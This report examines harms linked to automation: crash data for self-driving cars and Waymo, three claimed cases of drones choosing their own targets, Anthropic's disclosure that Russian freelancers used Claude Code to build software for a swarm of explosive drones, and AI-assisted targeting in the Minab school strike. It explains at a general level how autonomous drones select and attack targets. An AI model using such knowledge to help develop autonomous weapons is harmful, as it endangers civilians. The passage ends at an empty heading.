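Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, has required companies to report certain crashes of self-driving cars and cars with Level 2 systems under its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. Espeland (2026), of NHTSA, counted 1,493 separate crashes between July 2021 and June 2025 in which a self-driving system had been on at some point in the 30 seconds before impact. Most were minor. IIHS researchers studied 736 such crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged that only 22% were serious enough for an ordinary driver to have reported them to the police.

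The number of fatal reports is not the number of people killed by automation, because a death is counted even if another driver caused it, and some deaths involving Level 2 cars may be missing. NHTSA has acknowledged that many of these cars record little about whether the system was on, so a manufacturer may never learn that a crash had to be reported. The agency has since narrowed its reporting order, for instance by exempting less severe crashes involving self-driving cars when the damage is below a threshold, according to its Federal Register notice.

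A firmer but older count comes from NHTSA's investigation of Autopilot, which closed in April 2024 after identifying at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers' foreseeable misuse of the system had apparently played a role. That count covers one manufacturer and leaves out later crashes, so it is a minimum for driver assistance as a whole.

### Waymo's safety record

Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving car project, runs taxis with nobody at the wheel. The company reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. By its count, they were in 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. These figures include crashes that were not Waymo's fault.

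The human figure comes from police reports and official mileage estimates. Waymo's researchers restricted it to passenger vehicles on surface streets, excluding freeways, and gave more weight to the parts of each city where the taxis drive most. They also raised the figure to allow for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. This last adjustment favours Waymo, but without it the reduction would still be about 74%.

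IIHS independently reached similar results, which matters because a company has reasons to choose a flattering comparison. IIHS researchers studied about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024 and counted only crashes that people would normally report. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

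The comparison still has weaknesses. The human average includes people who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so beating it does not establish that the software drives better than a sober, attentive person. Waymo has not adjusted for the time of day. Its cars also keep to urban roads that the company has mapped in advance, a limitation that analysts raised in Quartz (2026), and the cities in its data get little snow. IIHS also objected that only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate a crash rate for its competitors. The institute considers the federal data too poor to monitor a large expansion continuously.

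At least two people have died in crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit vehicles waiting at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and killed a man in another car. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe died after running into the back of a Waymo that had slowed for a pedestrian and then being hit by another driver, who fled. The Waymo does not appear to have been at fault in either crash. The company does not publish judgements of fault, which it considers a legal question.

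### How many deaths to expect

An average human driver would also have a fairly small number of deaths over Waymo's mileage. In 2018, 36,560 people died on American roads, according to testimony by the NTSB, and Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year. That gives a rate of about 1.14 deaths per 100 million miles. The annual rate has risen and fallen since then, but any recent year would give an answer of three or four:

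271.3 million miles × 1.14 deaths per 100 million miles ≈ 3.1 deaths

The actual number of deaths could easily differ from 3.1 by chance. Statisticians usually model rare, independent events with the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of exactly *k* deaths, when the average is *m*, as *e*^(−*m*) × *m*^*k* / *k*!. The table compares a fleet as deadly as the national average with one that has 82% fewer deaths, or an average of 0.56 over the same distance.

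| Deaths in 271 million miles | Probability for an average fleet | Probability for a fleet with 82% fewer deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 57% |
| 1 | 14% | 32% |
| 2 | 22% | 9% |
| 3 | 22% | 2% |
| 4 or more | 38% | Under 1% |

Suppose the true count is two. An average fleet would record two or fewer deaths about 40% of the time, so this result would not be surprising even if the software were no safer than people. The 95% confidence interval would run from 92% fewer deaths than average to more than twice the average. Even with a count of zero, the interval would still narrowly include the average.

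The injury comparison is much firmer because it is based on far more events. Waymo's cars were in about 182 injury crashes, compared with about 1,023 expected at the human rate. Allowing for chance, a plausible range for Waymo's count is 157 to 210, which would mean a reduction of between 79% and 85%. That range doesn't account for any bias in the human figure.

The national death rate is also an imperfect benchmark for Waymo because it includes freeways and rural roads, where Waymo has driven few miles or none. It also counts each death once, while a fleet's safety record includes every crash involving one of its cars. The average American crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so an ordinary fleet would probably be involved in more than three fatal crashes over this distance.

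Waymo says it has not driven enough to make a statistically significant comparison of deaths, so it groups them with serious injuries. Its rates imply about three crashes in that combined category, compared with 58 for human drivers. This makes it likely that its cars are also involved in fewer deaths, but does not show how many fewer. If the true reduction in deaths is 82%, the difference would typically become statistically significant after around 500 million miles, or about 1.4 billion if the reduction is 50%.

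### The freeway suspension

Waymo's injury figures exclude freeways, where its most serious recent problems have occurred. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars drove into a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that on 11 November the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety".

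Waymo then suspended driverless freeway trips in all five of its 13 operating areas that offered them (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The company said the Route 101 incident involved no collisions or injuries. It had already paused freeway trips in May because of the same weakness, and in June it told federal regulators that its cars had entered closed work zones more than a dozen times. It had resumed the trips later in the year, but its corrections were evidently not enough.

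The three cars that entered the same closure illustrate a risk that average crash rates can hide. Every car running the same software can misread the same row of cones, whereas one human driver may misread it and the next may not. A company can correct all its cars with one update, if the update works. California wants proof that Waymo's cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before it lets them back on the freeway.

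## Drones that chose their own targets

Self-targeting drones find targets with much the same techniques that driverless taxis use to detect and avoid people. Journalists and officials have described each of three attacks as a first for such drones: one in Libya in 2020, a Ukrainian test near Bakhmut that became public in June 2026, and a Russian strike on Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Only the Zaporizhzhia strike is certain to have killed anyone, and no independent source has confirmed that software chose the target in any of the three.

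### From launch to impact

Developers first train an image-recognition model on thousands of pictures, until it can sort what appears on camera into categories such as "river", "military truck" or "person", according to Kramer's New York Times report, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. They load the model onto a small computer inside the drone and specify which categories it should attack. The International Committee of the Red Cross calls this kind of stored description a "target profile" in a 2021 statement, reproduced in Rešlová's teaching case on the laws of war, *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

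An operator gives the drone a route or an area. The drone navigates by satellite or by comparing the ground below with stored pictures of the terrain. Once the drone arrives, its computer examines the camera's images many times a second. A typical model assigns each object a category and a score for how well it fits that category. If a target category scores above a set threshold, the drone turns towards the object, keeps it in the middle of the frame and flies into it. Raising the threshold reduces attacks on things that are not targets, but makes the drone miss more real targets. The person who launches the drone knows what kind of thing it will attack and roughly where, but not which one or exactly when.

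Some loitering munitions have worked this way for decades with a simpler sensor. The Harpy, which Israel developed in the 1980s, can circle an area for up to nine hours and dives on any air defence radar it detects transmitting. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn pointed out in a Verge article, which Rešlová also reproduces, that very few civilians carry a powerful radar. He worried that a camera-based system might mistake a child for a soldier, and he called the rate of such errors in real use an open question.

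Some experts argue the opposite, that armies should have to put AI in their weapons. A shell or an unguided bomb can't detect what it is about to hit, while a drone with a camera can at least check before it strikes, as Kramer reports. Both arguments can be right, because such a drone may be safer for civilians than a shell but more dangerous than a pilot who can see the target clearly.

### Why jamming favours autonomy

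Most attack drones send video to a pilot, who sends back steering commands. A jammer drowns out this exchange with noise on the same frequencies. Radio signals weaken with the square of the distance, so a drone that is 10 km from its pilot and 1 km from a jammer of equal power receives the jammer's signal about 100 times as strongly as the pilot's.

The curve of the Earth also limits the range of the radio link. A common approximation for the longest link over flat ground, in kilometres, is 4.12 × (√*h*₁ + √*h*₂), where *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the heights of the two antennas in metres. If the pilot's antenna is on a 10-metre mast, the link to a drone flying at 100 metres can reach about 54 km. When the drone descends to 2 metres, the limit falls to about 19 km, and hills, trees and buildings shorten it further. The pilot therefore tends to lose the picture in the final dive, when he needs it most.

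In Komersant Ukrainian's *Ukrainian AI-powered drones are already selecting their own targets*, Roman Svitan, a Ukrainian military expert and flight instructor, gave jamming and the radio horizon as the reasons for putting AI on drones. Armies have other ways to deal with these problems, but each has a drawback. A fibre-optic cable cannot be jammed, but the drone has to unreel it all the way to the target. A drone can fly to fixed coordinates, but it will miss a truck that has moved. Software that locks onto a target for the last few seconds still needs a pilot who can see well enough to pick the target. Pilots have also become prime targets, according to Kramer.

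A drone that picks its own target needs no link to an operator and no pilot near the front. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that these advantages will end human targeting completely.

### Libya, March 2020

In March 2020 Libya's UN-recognised government, with Turkish support, went on the offensive against forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. A year later a UN Panel of Experts reported that as Haftar's forces retreated, armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" their supply convoys and troops. The panel said the autonomous systems were "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" to an operator.

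The Kargu-2 is a small quadcopter that an operator can fly by hand or let steer itself. Its Turkish manufacturer, STM, advertises machine-learning software that can recognise vehicles and people. According to the Lieber Institute article, the Kargu-2, unlike the Harpy, is designed for use against people and sets off its charge close to them.

The panel's words do not show that a robot killed someone on its own, although many journalists read them that way. By writing "or", the panel left open which kind of weapon had attacked whom, and government troops were also firing howitzers and long-range rockets in the same offensive. "Programmed to" describes what the drones could do without a link to an operator, not what they did. The phrase "significant casualties" appears to refer to the loss of Pantsir air defence vehicles, since it directly follows a sentence about those systems in the panel's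 text as Rešlová reproduces it. The Verge took the phrase to mean casualties among Haftar's forces.

The panel also did not explain in that passage how it knew that the drones were operating autonomously. *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, a commentary from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, pointed to the scant technical detail and concluded that it was impossible to say whether the attack was autonomous. The drones might have chosen their own targets, or they might only have locked onto and tracked targets, as heat-seeking missiles have long done. Someone watching from the ground could not have told the difference, and taking a drone apart afterwards does not always reveal which it did.

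Kallenborn, whose article helped start the excitement, had written that "if anyone was killed in an autonomous attack", it would probably be the first known case. Many later writers paid little attention to the "if". An NPR report quoted two sceptics. Ulrike Franke of the European Council on Foreign Relations questioned whether the drone had caused any casualties, and Jack McDonald of King's College London noted that it might have been under manual control.

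The panel's account raises a legal problem even if nobody died. The laws of war forbid attacks on people who are surrendering or too badly hurt to fight, and a retreating column is likely to include both. According to the Lieber Institute article, image recognition probably can't reliably identify someone who is unconscious or has an internal injury. Software can detect a dropped rifle more easily, but some soldiers who want to surrender can't drop one.

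### The test near Bakhmut

On 10 June 2026 New Scientist published a much more direct claim. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, chief executive of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, said at a press event hosted by Ukraine's embassy in London that autonomous drones had killed Russian soldiers near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar.

In his account, retold in SOFX's *Ukraine’s AI-Powered ‘Terminator’ Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control* (2026), a team launched ten quadcopters towards the front. They flew 3 to 5 km in about ten minutes and then switched to what he called "Terminator mode", in which the onboard software looked for targets and attacked them. The drones sent back no video and nobody could contact them. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes him as saying, "Everything it sees will be killed." The Ukrainians estimated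 the result as "a couple of soldiers, one truck", based on what piloted drones found there afterwards.

The account is technically plausible. The flight works out at 18 to 30 km/h, which is easy for a quadcopter, and image recognition software could already identify a truck or a person from the air. But the account rests on one man's word. No camera recorded the strikes. Piloted drones could show bodies and a wrecked truck, but artillery or ordinary attack drones, both common on this front line, might have killed the soldiers. Ukraine's defence ministry did not comment. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) considers official confirmation unlikely, and explains that weapons without a data link may leave no operator logs or video to check.

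Kokhanovskyy also stands to benefit from the story. Ukraine's rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack, and he told New Scientist, "I would love to operate without that restriction." He is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones that needs people only at the last step, according to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026). A successful test is good advertising for his company, particularly when the government is discussing looser rules with the defence industry, as other officials at the event indicated.

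On the other hand, he did not make the test sound very impressive. He described it as a single trial that his side never adopted more widely, and two soldiers and a truck is a modest result for ten drones. One academic who spoke to New Scientist concluded that the attack must have shown the military value of keeping people involved. If he had made the story up as a sales pitch, he would probably have claimed a better result. He was also admitting to something that could embarrass his government.

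However, the date of the test is hard to reconcile with accounts of the fighting. Kokhanovskyy spoke in June 2026 of a test about two years earlier, which would be mid-2024, the date Small Wars Journal gives. But SOFX and Komersant Ukrainian place it during a Ukrainian counteroffensive. Ukraine's major counteroffensive, which included attacks around Bakhmut, was in the summer and autumn of 2023. By mid-2024 Russia was the side attacking in that area, and its troops were fighting their way into Chasiv Yar. The test may have happened closer to three years before he described it, or "counteroffensive" may refer to a local counterattack. People often misremember dates, so the mismatch does not show that he made the story up, but a second witness or a document would have made it easy to resolve.

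Later accounts have overstated the claim. *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians* (dev.ua, 2026) changed the "couple of soldiers" to "several", and *Autonomous AI Drones Cause Fatalities in Ukraine Combat Test* (OECD, 2026), an AI-generated summary in an incident database, described the deaths as "confirmed".

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded beside a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), it killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. The drone was a Molniya, which looks like a model aeroplane, and it was flying in a group of about six.

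Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and a forensic team examined the wreckage of this drone and of others that had struck the city. They gave several reasons for thinking that no pilot was involved:

- The drones carried cameras but had no antennas, and none of the group was transmitting radio signals.
- They contained a Jetson Orin, a minicomputer made by Nvidia that costs a few hundred dollars and can run image recognition.
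- The data on the computer was not encrypted. It included pictures of the terrain, which would let the drone navigate by landmarks.
- The computer's code showed which kinds of object the drone had been trained to recognise and attack, among them propane tanks.

The investigators used this to reconstruct the drone's flight. People had programmed it to fly to a particular petrol station. As it got close, the software picked an exact target, most likely the propane tanks. But the drone failed to get round a building, hit a wall and exploded before it reached the tanks.

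The deaths are certain, but the rest has limited independent confirmation. Ukrainian officials showed New York Times reporters the remains of two other drones, and the reporters photographed the computer inside each. Nvidia confirmed from the photographs that these were Jetson Orins. The company does not sell them in Russia, but resellers sell them widely elsewhere. As Meduza points out, the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article.

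A Jetson is weak evidence by itself that a drone chose its own targets, because the module can also help a drone navigate or stay locked onto a target that a pilot has chosen. Ukrainian military intelligence has found the same module in a Russian cruise missile, the S-71M Monokhrom. It has also found a Jetson in a Shahed-type attack drone, where it is thought to help recognize targets when satellite navigation fails, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Deploys Upgraded Shahed Drones With Nvidia AI and Western Tech*. Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, nevertheless called the module "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI.

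The missing antennas are more informative because they rule out a pilot using radio. A pilot could still have used a fibre-optic cable, but a drone that failed to explode would have kept its cable reel, and specialists are unlikely to have overlooked it. The drone could also have been flying to a fixed point that people had chosen in advance. The only strong evidence against this is the code with its list of target categories, which only the Ukrainian side has read. Officials said the code came from the attack itself, while The Insider wrote that the computers came from the wreckage of other drones. If the code came from an intact drone of the same series, it is still good evidence about the drone that killed three people, though not quite as good as that drone's own memory.

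The Ukrainian account is probably correct, because it fits a pattern that began before the strike. Ukraine had already found wreckage with a camera and a minicomputer but no antenna, and its officials say Russia had been testing autonomous drones on Zaporizhzhia since May. A story about Russian killer robots is useful to Ukraine, but its officials let foreign journalists photograph part of the evidence, which is more than anyone has done for the other two cases.

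Even if every detail is right, the software made a fairly small decision. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, told the New York Times that "machines are making decisions to strike," but people had already decided to send an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city. The software chose only which part of the station to hit. Local officials say that Russia had been aiming these trials at petrol station pumps and tanks, and at military recruitment offices, for unclear reasons. As far as anyone knows, the three victims did not match any target category. They died because people sent the drone to a place where civilians were likely to be and because the drone could not steer round a building. Nobody can say whether a hit on the propane tanks would have killed fewer people or many more.

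### Which of them was first

| | Libya, 2020 | Near Bakhmut, 2023 or 2024 | Zaporizhzhia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who says so** | A UN panel | One drone maker | Ukrainian officials, experts and forensic investigators |
| **Physical evidence** | Little technical detail | Bodies and a truck seen from the air, no footage of the strikes | Wreckage, Nvidia computers, code read only by the Ukrainian side |
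| **Deaths confirmed?** | No | No | Yes, three named people |
| **Autonomy confirmed?** | No | No | Not independently |

The careful versions of these claims conflict less than the headlines suggest. Bondar called Zaporizhzhia the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, similarly wrote of the first deaths inflicted by Russia without a human in the loop. Both can be true even if Ukrainian drones killed Russian soldiers years earlier. SOFX described the Bakhmut test as the first "publicly acknowledged" case, which would be accurate even if nobody had admitted to earlier ones.

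There may well have been earlier deaths. dev.ua mentions reports from 2023 that Ukrainian drones were already finding and attacking targets without human help. The targets were vehicles rather than infantry, but vehicles usually have people in them. The Harpy, a drone that attacks radars, could have killed people in the same way long before that, because radars usually have crews nearby. Under the broadest definitions even a landmine qualifies, because nobody approves the attack when someone steps on it.

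In the most dramatic version of the claim, a machine looked for people, selected one and killed him without anyone's approval. Only Kokhanovskyy has described this happening, and his evidence for the deaths themselves is the weakest of the three. The evidence from Zaporizhzhia is far better, but the target there was apparently a tank of gas. Nobody can currently date the first such killing. Kallenborn's explanation in 2021 was that autonomy is a matter of programming, so a Kargu-2 choosing its own targets looks exactly like one under manual control.

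### Attack-drone software written with Claude

Both armies have continued to develop these weapons. Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said in July 2026 that the country was testing drones that select their own targets in Russian-occupied Crimea. No deaths from those tests had been reported when Meduza covered them in August. In September, the American AI company Anthropic described in unusual detail how a small team can build the software.

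Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes malicious uses of its AI model Claude that the company had disrupted since December 2025. It included conventional weapons for the first time, with three cases in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. In one Russian case, developers used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, to write and test software for a swarm of explosive drones.

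The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation* (2026) lists what the developers built. One part let the drones share information and carry on if some of them failed. Another steered a drone into its target using the onboard camera and gave the command to detonate. A small onboard language model controlled whether the drone attacked, observed or returned to base. Another module was for locating enemy drone pilots from their radio signals. The developers had also trained an image classifier on captured battlefield footage from Ukraine to label what was in view as "friendly" or "enemy", with Russian equipment counted as friendly.

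The target categories included "person", and Anthropic said the system could select a target and order the detonation without human involvement. That is a larger decision than the software made in Zaporizhzhia, where it apparently looked for propane tanks. The developers used a simulator and repeatedly entered the same coordinates in Ukraine's Donetsk region as a demonstration strike point. The Insider's summary describes software and simulations but no attacks, so this case is evidence of what people are trying to build and is not counted among the deaths.

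Anthropic concluded that the developers were a small group of freelancers who took both civilian and military work, rather than part of the Russian state. They had used eight of their nine accounts only for work unrelated to weapons. They appeared to have ties to a regional university and to a research centre of the Russian Academy of Sciences. They also claimed to have money from the defence ministry and from Russia's Advanced Research Foundation, which funds military research, but Anthropic could not verify this. Anthropic is the only source for the case, but it had direct access to the accounts and little to gain from disclosing that its product had helped to design a weapon.

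This was misuse rather than misalignment, since Claude wrote the software its users wanted. In a separate case, Anthropic found that a Russian espionage group had stolen a complete software development kit for a drone vision system in a hacking campaign that used Claude. The group then spent several days working out how the system was built.

Anthropic blocked the drone developers' accounts and used what it learned to improve its safeguards. But Claude Code had saved its work directly into the project's files, so the developers presumably still have the software.

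## Strikes in which AI helped to pick the target

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The school was on an American target list, and officers approved the strike while using a targeting support system. Because people made the final decision, it is hard to tell how much the software contributed to the deaths.

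### How a location becomes a target

The main American system is the Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone footage with AI. A target goes through several stages before a strike, and people at each stage tend to treat the results of the previous stage as settled.

The process starts with old intelligence. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains a database of thousands of potential targets, each with an identifying number and an agency responsible for keeping its entry current, according to the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). The database dates from the 1980s, still relies heavily on manual updates, and has an automated replacement that is years late, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, a summary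 of Los Angeles Times reporting. An entry can become wrong when a building changes use, and the responsible analysts can catch this only if they look at the site again.

Maven then adds new intelligence, combining radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other sources into one picture of the battlefield, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Image recognition marks vehicles and buildings, and language models such as Anthropic's Claude summarise documents. According to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in bad weather or poor visibility. Human analysts were correct 84% of the time. The software has probably improved since then. An analyst who opens the original image can catch a wrong label, but may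 not notice that one symbol on the map comes from that morning's satellite pass and another from a ten-year-old file.

Before the war with Iran, Maven suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to the Washington Post's sources. Someone can check the suggested targets against the no-strike list, the Pentagon's register of hospitals, schools and other protected sites, and remove any that appear on it, but this check may miss protected sites if the list is out of date.

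Legal advisers then review the targets, and a commander, usually a three-star general or admiral, approves them. In the last day or two before a strike, reviewers check again that each target is legitimate, according to Albergotti (2026) in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, an article for the news site Semafor. If something looks odd, they can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel. Target vetting, a formal check on the accuracy of the underlying intelligence, is optional.

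Finally, an operator uses the same program to compare the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch the result, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, which draws on Pentagon demonstrations. Checking the site again just before launch is the last chance to notice signs of civilian use, such as a playground.

Software has sped up the early stages much more than the review. The reporter Katrina Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards. If a careful review took half an hour, 1,000 targets would need about 63 eight-hour shifts and 5,000 would need about 313. Each target gets less attention unless there are many more reviewers.

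### Why reviewers agree with the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Psychologists divide the mistakes it causes into two kinds. In an error of commission, someone acts on a wrong recommendation, as the Patriot crews did in 2003. In an error of omission, someone misses a problem because the machine raised no alarm.

Even diligent, intelligent reviewers can develop this bias. Suppose that 95 of every 100 proposed targets are correct. A reviewer who spends half an hour on each target will find one mistake every ten hours on average. If the system improves to 99 correct targets in 100, the reviewer will find one every 50 hours. Checking therefore feels less worthwhile as the software gets better, even though a single mistake may kill a hundred people. Reviewers also rarely learn which of their approvals were wrong, so they have little reason to become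 more suspicious.

Even a diligent reviewer can miss an error if the recommendation and the evidence for it come from the same source. Someone who checks Maven's proposal against the database Maven took it from will find that the two agree, even if the database is wrong. Giving reviewers time and reasons to disagree addresses automation bias, but they also need a second source to catch this kind of error. The Minab strike seems to have involved both problems.

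### How the school stayed on the list

Satellite images from 2013 showed the building that later became the school in the same compound as a base of the Revolutionary Guard, an Iranian paramilitary force. By early 2016, a wall separated them and the building had its own entrance, according to the Washington Post's analysis of satellite images. An outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017. The school taught children of Guard officers and other local children, according to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). Neither the parents' jobs nor the base next door made the school a lawful target.

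In 2019 an American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The Decoder reports that the tool was not connected to the official target database, so the note never reached the people who developed targets. Others later reviewed the building several times without correcting its entry. In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Tim Kaine complained that the department had kept revalidating the school as a military target and asked what procedure analysts have for raising such concerns (Kaine, 2026).

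The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that the images used for targeting were seven years old. If so, they dated from about 2019, when the wall, the entrance and the play area were already there, so the age of the images cannot fully explain the mistake. Someone must also have mistaken the site in them for a naval base, probably because the entry described one.

Commanders had another chance to catch the error shortly before the war. The software for developing targets included alerts that intelligence on some sites was badly out of date, according to The New Arab's summary of a CNN investigation, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Common Dreams reports that three sources told CNN senior commanders had received warnings that the targets "needed to be re-vetted". The commanders bypassed the warnings and approved the strikes.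 According to Cohen's later CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, two of the sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets, and that it contributed directly to the strike on the school.

The no-strike list did not help either. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's civilian protection office, told the Associated Press that people there knew the list was out of date. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth then cut the office's staff, which stopped it from updating the list.

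### The strike and its death toll

Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 on the morning of the strike, a school day. Teachers in Minab started calling parents to collect their children, and at 10:15 state media announced that schools across the country were closing. An early official account put the strike at 10:45, but a teacher who survived it and a father who was waiting outside put it after 11:15. Many children were still at the school. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* estimates that 170 to 264 pupils were present and reports that three missiles hit the compound. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that two American cruise missiles had hit the school itself, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

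The United States has not formally accepted responsibility, and President Trump said in June, "I don't think it was us." The evidence against his claim is strong. Eight munitions experts who examined a video for the Washington Post identified a Tomahawk missile hitting a building near the school, and neither Iran nor Israel has Tomahawks. Cohen's sources said the US military's first assessments, completed within a week, had indicated that the United States was responsible.

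The number of dead is less certain. *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) gives the Iranian authorities' early figures. Airwars (2026), a London-based group that investigates civilian deaths in war, compiled its own list from dozens of sources.

| Who gave the figure | Total killed | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian authorities in March, in Amnesty International | 168 | At least 110, though the boys and girls listed add up to 120 |
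| Iranian state media in March, in the Washington Post | At least 175 | No separate figure |
| Iranian state media, as Cohen reported in July | 182 | 168 |
| Minab's prosecutor in April, in Airwars | 156, including a fetus | 120 pupils |
| Airwars, updated in October | At least 157, all named | 123 |
| UN mission, in EconoTimes | 157 | 123 |

The best figure is probably close to 157. The explosions left about 40% of the bodies unidentifiable at first, so early overcounting is likely, and the figure of 182 may come from mistaking the total of 168 for the number of children. The prosecutor's lower number is also credible because it was politically awkward. State media had reported 168, and that number had become a national symbol. Iran's negotiators called themselves "Minab 168", and its footballers wore "#168" pins when they arrived at the World Cup, even after the prosecutor's announcement.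 The UN's figures match those of Airwars exactly, so the two may not be independent. Airwars' upper estimate is 168, according to the Associated Press.

### What part did AI play at Minab?

In March 2026, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign told Albergotti that humans were to blame. They said the base was a fixed target that the military had chosen in advance from a list compiled over decades, while its AI was mostly for finding unknown or moving targets. Analysts had missed public information about the school and changes in satellite images. Albergotti argued that AI probably would not have made this mistake, since even an internet search would have turned up the school.

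Bloomberg later reported a larger role for AI, citing people involved in the Pentagon's unpublished review. According to EconoTimes' summary, military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard site, and Maven then listed it among its recommended targets for the first day. Some staff at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site, and Bloomberg linked the lack of an assessment to staff cuts. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the strike.

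Both accounts trace the error to an outdated entry that people had failed to correct, but they differ on whether the software contributed to it. Bloomberg's sources were probably better placed to know, because they had worked on the review and spoke after months of investigation. Albergotti's point about what AI could have noticed may be true of a system set up to look for schools, but it doesn't show what Maven did with this entry. However, both accounts rely on anonymous sources, and officials who approved the strike might find it convenient to blame software.

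Other reporting makes it hard to treat AI as the main cause. A former senior defence official told the Washington Post that the site had probably been on a target list for a long time, so officers might have attacked it without Maven. CNN's sources said commanders bypassed explicit warnings, possibly ones shown in the software, which is a different failure from trusting a recommendation too much. Most likely, people supplied the faulty information and chose not to recheck it, while Maven helped them act on it quickly and may have made it look more reliable. If Bloomberg is right that the software recommended the target, the deaths in Minab are AI-linked, but a count should not attribute them to AI alone.

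Publishing the review could settle several points:

- whether Maven put the school forward because of its own analysis or simply passed on the old entry;
- whether anyone saw a warning about this particular site, and who decided to proceed;
- whether the optional vetting took place, and how long the approving officer spent on the target;
- what evidence the investigators had that staff relied on Maven too much.

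It could not show for certain what would have happened without Maven. According to Cohen, the investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April, and by early July the command had not ordered the DIA's usual in-depth review of the intelligence. An American official told Cohen that the independent investigation had replaced that review and that the delay came from a need to examine failures going back years. Bloomberg reported in October that senior officials planned to delay publication until after the November elections, according to EconoTimes.

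### More AI as the remedy

Central Command responded to the strike partly by using AI for more tasks. The command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), another summary of Bloomberg's reporting. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts determine whether a building is civilian. The military has also added more public information and tightened its procedures for rechecking planned targets before a strike.

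This is a sensible use of the technology. Software can quickly compare thousands of sites with current maps, which is tedious for people, and such a check could well have found the school. It would also give reviewers the second source they lacked, provided the software consults public information instead of repeating the database.

But Maven still cannot correct the official database, so a person has to enter each correction there, and the 2019 note shows how that can fail. New alerts also won't help if a commander has decided to ignore them. If the software finds nothing suspicious, reviewers may check less than before. The change would be safer if an unresolved alert blocked a strike until someone had investigated it, much as an open gate cuts the power to a factory robot.

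### The vehicle at Barisha

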